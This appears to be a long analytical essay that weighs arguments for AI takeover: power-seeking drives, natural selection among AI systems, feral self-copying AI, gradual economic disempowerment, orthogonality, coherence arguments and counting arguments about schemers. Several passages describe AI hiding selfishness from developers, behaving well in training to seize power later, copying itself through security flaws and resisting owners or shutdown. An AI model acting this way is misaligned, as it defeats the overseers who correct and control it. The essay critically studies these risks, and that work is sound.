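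Two more of the cases concern the philosopher John Searle and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment is meant to show that running a program is not the same as understanding, and it sets no limit on what AI can do. But Armstrong and colleagues derive a prediction from the intuitions behind it, that AI made of hand-written symbols would fail, and it did. They also split Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark them. 42% of the volunteers' marks were true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 127 correct predictions out of 147.

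Kurzweil also proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that is supposed to govern both evolution and technology. The study tests such claims by asking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently. Kurzweil's law fails this test because a meteor or a worse Black Death could easily have changed the timing. The test also raises a problem for S1, which would be false today if one country had used its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to impose a world government. The succession argument therefore depends on the historical accident that this didn't happen in the 1940s.

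The fifth case is Omohundro's paper on AI drives, the source of P3. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of its thesis. They judge the weak version, that an AI of generic design *could* come to seek resources and protect itself, to be nearly certain. They argue that the strong version, that it very likely *would*, needs further assumptions, because many people turn down powerful careers and have no wish to improve themselves. Omohundro's supporters must therefore hold either that AI systems would have different motives from these people, or that the same people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. They must also assume that the drives would be strong enough for the AI to sacrifice everything else to them. Armstrong and colleagues find these assumptions plausible but unproven.

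It still values Omohundro's paper as a simplified model, comparable to supply and demand curves in economics. Designers can use the model to explain how and why their own system would depart from it. On this reading, Omohundro gives a good warning about what could happen, but the power-seeking argument requires a prediction of what will happen.

The study offers one further reason to take the strong version seriously. Critics had repeatedly proposed easy ways to make such an AI safe, and each time the people who had issued the warnings found a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues, who thank MIRI under its earlier name for its support, count this as some evidence for the warnings. But the people who issued the warnings were judging their own critics' proposals, and a flaw in a proposed safeguard doesn't prove that the AI would be dangerous without it.

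## Do greater intelligence and competition lead to control by AI?

Both takeover arguments depend on people building AI that surpasses them. In the succession argument, S2 and S3 are meant to establish this, and they also supply most of P1. Sutton's other two steps must establish that nobody will stop the development and that power goes to the most intelligent.

### Can machines surpass the brain?

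The usual argument for S3 starts from the premise that the brain is a physical system. Neurons obey the same laws as everything else, and no known law lets cells think but prevents silicon from doing so. A machine could therefore match a brain in principle. It could probably also surpass one, because the human brain had to be small enough to pass through the birth canal and efficient enough to run on a hunter-gatherer's diet. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that the brain is severely limited in speed and memory.

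Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, estimates that microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would have over 11 days to think about each second of a conversation. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and a processor needs many steps to imitate one of them. Machines have a more certain advantage in copying, since anyone with enough hardware can run a thousand copies of an expert program, while a human expert takes decades to raise and educate.

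Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny that a machine could even match human intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Even if both claims are true, machines could still surpass us unless modelling the brain is the only way to reach human-level intelligence. Engineers have often matched a natural ability by other means. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings, and Stockfish beats chess grandmasters without simulating their brains. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques.

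Recent progress has weakened one reply that someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith could make, that beating people at games proves little because chess has fixed rules and ordinary life doesn't. OpenAI's models have begun to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and a new proof often takes an idea that nobody has had before. Success in one field still falls short of superintelligence. Sutton himself thinks that large language models, the technology behind most of this progress, are a dead end, but he doesn't think their limits rule out superintelligence. He told Patel that they imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that systems that learn from experience will supersede them.

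The succession argument doesn't depend on S2. Sutton predicts an age of designed intelligence, in which we understand how minds work and can change them as we like. Today's developers have little of this understanding. Hendrycks observes that they used to talk about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it, because the systems largely teach themselves. If companies reach superintelligence this way, S2 will be false and S3 true, and the rest of the argument will be unaffected.

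P1 requires AI agents as well as intelligence, and companies are already building such agents. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hendrycks expects people to give such agents increasingly open-ended goals, since an agent told to "find new ways to make money" needs less supervision than one with a detailed brief. So unless somebody stops the work, P1 and S3 look likely to come true.

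### Will anybody stop?

Sutton supports S1 by saying that there is no consensus about how the world should be run, and he would not want one imposed. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, rejects centralised control based on fear and recommends "decentralized cooperation". He still needs a reason to think that rivals won't agree to stop.

Competition is the most obvious reason AI might gain control. Hendrycks argues that companies and countries that resist automation will lose ground to those that embrace it, until the resisters no longer matter. This resembles technological determinism, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, divides into two forms. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, which is all Hendrycks's argument requires, society pushes back but technology has more influence.

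Jedlička rejects the arguments that greater intelligence and competition lead to control by AI. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that an invention makes something possible, but people decide whether to do it. People have sometimes held back. After Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, although they resumed them under safety rules soon afterwards.

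A determinist would reply that human cloning offers no military advantage and little profit, while superintelligence might offer both. The powerful countries kept their nuclear weapons, and a single builder might be enough to produce a dangerous superintelligence. Restraint failed where a weapon looked useful and inspection was weak. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and went on to run an enormous secret programme. These are good reasons to expect AI to be harder to restrain than cloning, but they don't show that restraint is impossible, particularly while the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are difficult to hide.

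On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond our understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position.

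A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 to e^0.76 ≈ 2.1, which is roughly like going from guessing among 2.7 equally likely continuations to guessing among 2.1.

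Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, he pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one lab isn't equivalent to the same loss at another. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after its initial training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warned that capping only initial training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He suggested embedding outside evaluators in the labs, whereas OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier.

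The exchange weakens the inference from S1, because it concerns rivals limiting themselves without a world government. But the rivals haven't agreed on anything yet, and a lab that fully followed the proposal could still reach superintelligence, only later. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to provoke much larger reactions, including mass movements and open conflict, an upheaval he calls a "social singularity". It could halt the development of AI or speed it up, as fear of a German bomb sped up the Manhattan Project. Neither competition nor the historical cases establish that restraint will fail permanently.

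### Does intelligence bring power?

The best-known evidence for S4 is that humans dominate animals much stronger than themselves. Hendrycks notes that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on us. Among humans, though, the most intelligent people don't generally rule. For example, politicians decided what to do with the atomic bomb that physicists had built.

S4's defenders can answer that differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with the difference between people and gorillas. Money, charm or a famous surname easily outweighs a small difference in intelligence. A large enough difference might outweigh all of these, and a superintelligence could have that large an advantage over people.

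Human history complicates the comparison with gorillas. Our species is around 300,000 years old and was fairly rare for most of that time, so clever individuals were evidently not enough. In the interview with Sutton, Patel drew on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to explain that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to find, kill and safely eat an Arctic seal. People learned it over many generations, each imitating and slightly improving on the last. Boudry and Friederich also attribute human dominance to collective intelligence in particular.

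This partly supports S4. AI systems start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and Hendrycks expects them to cooperate on a larger scale than we can, since a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships. But it also means a superintelligence would compete with governments, armies and companies, which already know and can do far more than any one person.

Sutton borrows his definition of intelligence from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". That ability also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a body, so a genius in a locked cell can achieve very little. This is a further difficulty for S4, which holds only if AI acquires these things too. Competition might lead to that, either by favouring AI systems that grab resources or by pressing people to hand resources over.

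### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, develops the first possibility. He points out that astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity, and he thinks we can likewise predict some traits of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it. His substitute for the astronomers' regularities is natural selection, which needs only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

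- Variation: individuals differ.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some kinds spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, and web browsers meet them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, users left it for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology. AI systems also meet the conditions, since companies make many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy the more successful ones more often.

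The Price equation describes how selection changes a population. Let *z* be how much of a trait an individual has and *w* the number of copies it leaves. Then the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

where a bar or E marks an average, Cov is covariance and Δ*z* is the difference between an individual and its copies. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second covers changes that occur during copying.

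Suppose that half of all AI agents never break the law (*z* = 0) and the other half break it whenever they can get away with it (*z* = 1). Companies make 1 copy of each law-abiding agent and 1.2 copies of each lawbreaker, because the lawbreakers earn more. The average *w* is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05, so the lawbreakers' share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%, in one generation. Now suppose that developers retrain one in twelve of the lawbreaking copies to be law-abiding. The second term becomes −0.05/1.1, so the share stays at 50%.

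The equation is true by definition and can't show which traits will spread. Hendrycks's prediction depends on the separate empirical claim that selfish AI systems will usually leave more copies. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to bear his own.

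He gives several reasons to think AI will go the same way. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. And people are less likely to switch off an AI that has made itself hard to remove from a company's daily work. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this competition. His version of S4 therefore depends on S1, and doubts about restraint apply to both.

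### Domesticated and feral machines

Dogs also satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds have become gentler and more obedient. Breeders kept dogs that attacked people from having puppies, which made the covariance between aggression and reproduction negative. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which covers deliberate breeding, but he bases his expectation that AI will be selfish on blind selection in the wild.

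Boudry and Friederich argue that the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI systems to release, copy and retire, and they tend to reject those that are disobedient or deceitful. *Instrumental succession* offers a related warning against assuming that AI will behave like animals, whose goals evolution shaped to serve reproduction. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal systems just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were to "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision.

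In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw much the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they think that even breeding could go wrong. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that farmers breed animals and plants for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species.

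Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for intelligence for decades without making them harder to control. But as he and Friederich observe, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build AI that has such a conception.

A system with that knowledge might realise that people reject selfish AI, and so hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who uses selection to explain selfishness, but a takeover doesn't require selfishness to come from selection. It might come from training, or from the instrumental reasoning in P3, and if the system hid it, selection by people would fail to remove it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry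 (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure during testing.

The two sides also disagree about who the breeders are. According to Boudry, his opponents argue that anybody can copy and modify an AI whose developers publish it, and that some users will select for addictiveness or skill at attacking computers. He answers that this is still breeding, done by many people with different tastes, just as thousands of medieval farmers bred crops. This variety makes it less likely that AI everywhere will become selfish in the same way, but it offers limited protection if a few dangerous breeds are enough for AI to take control.

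There is already some experimental evidence that AI could go feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves. If such systems spread and varied, imperfect attempts to wipe them out would favour the ones best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For this reason, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of their work, calls for "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction.

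Boudry expects a stalemate instead. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that our ancestors were an exception, since they hunted several species of large animal to extinction. He attributes this to the gap in intelligence and says that feral AI would have to compete with tame AI on our side. But this exception is what makes S4 plausible. If he is right about the tame AI, we would be safe because the most intelligent systems shared our goals, and according to P2, not all of them will.

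### When AI no longer needs people

Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to test Butler's idea that machines would treat us kindly because they needed us. In the model, each AI system either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to copy itself. Needing people does not by itself favour the helpful systems. If people become richer and healthier and can support more AI, the systems that only copy themselves benefit as much as the helpful ones, without using any resources to help.

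Helping people can still benefit AI systems, as a form of insurance. Systems of the same lineage share software and hardware, so one fault can disable thousands at once, and people then decide which to restore. If people favour the systems that helped them, selection favours some helpfulness. This fails if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or once AI can repair itself well enough, even if people judge perfectly. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. And selection may favour some help but too little for humans to survive. These results depend on the model's assumptions, such as that selfish AI activity harms people. They suggest that Butler was right only while AI could not manage without us.

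Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to institutions, and their mechanism doesn't require AI to be selfish. They argue that people keep institutions working for them both explicitly, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where schooling and the rule of law helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

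If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let AI decide. Wages fall as a share of income, and people have less to spend and less bargaining power. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to please its citizens. People might try to use their votes to protect their incomes, but the companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

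Many governments funded by oil revenue rather than taxes are autocratic, as the theory would predict. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Citizens' explicit control of a state can evidently survive a large fall in the state's dependence on their taxes, at least if the country still needs their labour.

Jedlička objects that, in this account, each loss of influence leads to another and nobody organises effective resistance, although people have often done so in the past. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that successful movements often relied on implicit control. Workers could strike because factories needed them, and soldiers could refuse to fire. If AI ran the factories and the weapons, resistance would be much less effective. The objection is therefore strongest early on, while people are still needed, and Jedlička does expect the conflict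 to begin before or during the spread of AI. Whether people act in time is hard to deduce from general principles.

### How one per cent could become half

A simple calculation shows how a transfer might happen without anybody seizing anything. Suppose that firms run by AI hold 1% of the world's resources and grow by 5% a year, while everyone else's resources grow by 2%. After *t* years the firms' share is

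1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 99 × 1.02^*t*)

The share reaches half when (1.05/1.02)^*t* = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 159 years. It rises slowly at first, to about 4% after 50 years and 15% after 100.

Everyone else would have 23 times as many resources as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this sort of outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but lose influence over the economy. They think it could turn into absolute disempowerment if AI firms outbid people for land and energy.

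The result depends on how large the gap in growth is and how long it lasts. If the gap closes after 50 years, the share of AI-run firms stays at 4%. If AI-run firms grow by 3% a year, they take about 471 years to reach half, compared with 19 years if they grow by 30%. Fast growth is often temporary, since companies run out of customers and rivals copy them. But rivals that copied AI-run firms by putting AI in charge would add to the AI-run share, so the gap between AI-run firms in general and everyone else might last longer than any one firm's lead.

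It also depends on nobody redistributing the gains. Suppose a tax moves 2% of the AI firms' resources to everyone else at the end of each year. The firms' share then never passes 30%. A tax of about 2.9% would stop their share from growing at all. A modest tax could therefore prevent the outcome if governments were still willing to collect it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would be, since the firms would have the money and the motive to lobby against it.

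Finally, the calculation is about resources that AI manages, but AI can manage resources without controlling them. Investment companies manage trillions of dollars for clients who can take their money back. If people own the AI-run firms and can replace the software, sell the shares or spend the profits, the firms could manage half of all resources and people would still be in charge.

Owners might well keep that power. Shareholders already own companies whose work they don't understand, and courts enforce their rights against managers who know much more. A company's AI would have no legal claim to the company's assets unless lawmakers gave it one.

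Those who expect a takeover reply that legal control can mean little in practice. AI may make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to review, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which insist on close oversight will fall behind. An owner may then have the right to overrule the AI but not know when to use it, and replacing the AI may just mean buying another one. But a takeover requires an irreversible loss of control, and an owner who can still say no hasn't lost control irreversibly. The loss would become irreversible only if saying no stopped working, because the AI resisted or because the courts and police that enforce the owner's decision were no longer under human control.

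## Would a highly capable AI have goals that conflict with human ones?

An AI would resist its owner only if its goals differed from the owner's. P2 is the claim that some highly capable agents will have goals that conflict seriously with ours. Defenders of P2 have argued for it from the nature of intelligence, the logic of choice, the number of possible goals and the history of evolution.

### The orthogonality thesis

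The orthogonality thesis is the usual answer to a common initial objection to P2, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to harm us. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve almost any goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculating digits of pi forever. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

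The idea goes back to Hume, who thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes a glass contains poison will put it down only if they also want to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any moral facts, and still have no wish to act on them.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate an agent, it might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or it might plan superbly without ever acquiring them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

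These are good arguments about what is possible, but they don't establish what is likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis also implies that a superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo", in which they argue that hostile AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown it to be probable.

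Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict a superintelligence's goals even if the orthogonality thesis is true. If its designers know how to give it the goal they want, we can predict that it will have that goal. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. In either case, P2 could be false even though the thesis is true. The thesis removes one reason for rejecting P2, but P2 still needs a separate argument to support it.

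### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

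Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the best means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for a good way to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth fighting. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is like the foot soldier. It considers only how to win the game, so it threatens nobody. An AI more like the general could take over the world, but it could also reconsider its goals, so we can't assume that it would keep a monstrous one.

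Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go-playing AI, "AlphaGo+++". They think those who fear such a system make an arbitrary assumption about what it could work out. These people suppose that, like Omohundro's chess robot, it could work out that it can't win while switched off, and also that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

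That would be arbitrary, but a defender of P2 can allow the machine all three thoughts. A superintelligence could understand that people consider some things more important than Go, and predict what they will do about it, without caring. People who give up a goal on reflection usually do so because it clashes with something else they value. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because the game is supposed to be fun for both. An agent that valued only winning would have nothing to weigh against it.

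Müller and Cannon anticipate this answer and doubt that anyone can have a moral insight without being moved by it. But that is the old dispute over Hume, and anyone who relies on moral insight to keep AI safe has to show that it would motivate a machine. Even if it did, moral reflection might not favour us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view.

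Their objection succeeds against the view that orthogonality is obvious for every kind of mind, but it is weaker against P2, which requires only that some capable agents have conflicting goals. Many highly intelligent people have had terrible goals and thought about them at length.

### Money pumps

An AI might also have no stable goals, and so none that could conflict with ours. Coherence arguments are meant to rule this out by showing that any sufficiently capable agent will act as though it were maximising a single quantity, expected utility.

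If that is true, there is much more reason to expect conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both. But if both projects need energy and there isn't enough for both, the two people will conflict.

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is

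EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over every way *s* the world might be, *p*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives it, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* if the world is that way. A bet on a fair coin that brings 10 units of utility for heads and −4 for tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore take the bet if refusing is worth less than 3.

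In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why an AI should care about this formula just because it is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent that departs from it can lose things it wants. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has what it started with but is three pence poorer. A trader can repeat this process, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent has no money left.

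The full argument goes as follows:

- Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards and no better off in any way.
- Sufficiently advanced AI will not make such choices.
- So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Its defenders often cite a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

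- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble.

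Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the theorem has nothing to do with money pumps or losses. Showing that breaking each axiom exposes an agent to a loss takes a further argument, and Thornley thinks no such argument works for completeness. Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

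An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid money pumps that exploit the gap, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility. If it holds the egg and a dollar, it might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. But it doesn't have to make both swaps, and it can adopt the rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. With that foresight, it would avoid any path that led only to things worse than what it was giving up.

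Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict how an AI will behave. He finds a gap in the argument for another axiom, continuity, because nobody has produced a money pump for it. An AI that gave infinite weight to some disaster might pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, however small. That may be odd, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the AI gets something it wants for its penny.

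Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Anyone who wants to exploit a board or an AI can usually find an easier method than a money pump, such as lying to it. Obeying the axioms in every situation also takes an impractical amount of computation, so developers may do better to work on other things. Bales accepts only the weaker claim that pressure to avoid losses will push AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often faces or where somebody is likely to exploit it.

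Even a successful coherence argument would lend P2 little support, because it concerns how consistently an AI pursues its goals, while P2 depends on what those goals are. An agent that wanted above all to keep people in charge could also maximise expected utility, and would protect us more consistently as a result.

### Having a goal without maximising anything

Grace argues that "goal-directed" also changes meaning during the argument. Companies have good commercial reasons to build AI that can achieve a given objective, so AI will probably be goal-directed in that sense. But the danger comes from utility maximisation, which gives a system a reason to control anything that could affect the result.

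No real system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations would be unmanageable. Grace calls real systems that push towards a goal "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough scale. A thermostat is at the low end, and a cleverer one that also controls the windows is a little higher. Near the high end is a system that pays for research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68°F.

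Useful AI might be much less goal-directed than dangerous AI. Grace imagines a household robot that follows an enormous number of rules, each specifying a movement for a particular situation. It tidies the house reliably but doesn't tend to find strange new ways of tidying or make itself more consistent. An AI that works for Walmart might also plan and forecast like someone trying to make the company profitable, without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brain with nanotechnology.

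If an AI that single-mindedly maximises a goal does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, customers may prefer a less single-minded system, and developers could make money by selling one. Similarly, employers often favour staff who follow the rules over those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

When Grace wrote this in 2022, she could imagine an economy in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators. Companies have since moved up her scale by building agents that work towards a goal for hours or days. No one yet knows how far up the scale the danger begins, and Grace is right that only evidence can settle it.

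### Counting possible goals

The counting argument is meant to show that a trained AI's goals would probably be bad for humans. There are vastly more possible goals that leave no room for humans than goals that leave some. So unless training selects strongly for the human-friendly ones, the AI will probably end up with one of the others.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applied this to "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well now would help it achieve that goal later. In that sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

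Getting from "more" to "more likely" requires something like the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle works for dice because their makers design them to land on each face equally often. In other cases, as with Alexander's alien starship, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

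- If you join two random points on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies the method for drawing the line. For AI, training corresponds to that method. Developers mostly use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whatever direction reduces its errors.

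Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to match answers to problems. The training set contained only 992 problems, about 0.001% of the total. There are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to get all 992 right, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. By the counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and learned nothing else, but it could solve problems it had never seen.

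Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training produced a network whose weights were close to those of the failed networks, yet it got 98.5% of new examples right. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

The best reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network's weights, because those are what training chooses. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a simpler behaviour leaves more of the weights free to vary. In a toy system with ten on/off switches, a rule that fixes three switches leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings satisfy it. Only 2³ = 8 settings satisfy a rule that fixes seven. If all settings are equally likely, the simpler rule is 16 times as likely. Addition is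 far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings predicts that the network will learn to add.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay by Belrose and Pope, argues that this corrected count still gives reason to worry about an AI's goals. Helpfulness is a rather specific goal, and an AI could have a simpler one or one it acquired more or less by accident. Examples can't rule out those goals the way they ruled out wrong sums, because a schemer with any of them would give the right answers in training. But this argument assumes that the AI understands it is in training and can plan around that fact. Byrnes agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to dismiss that sort of scheming.

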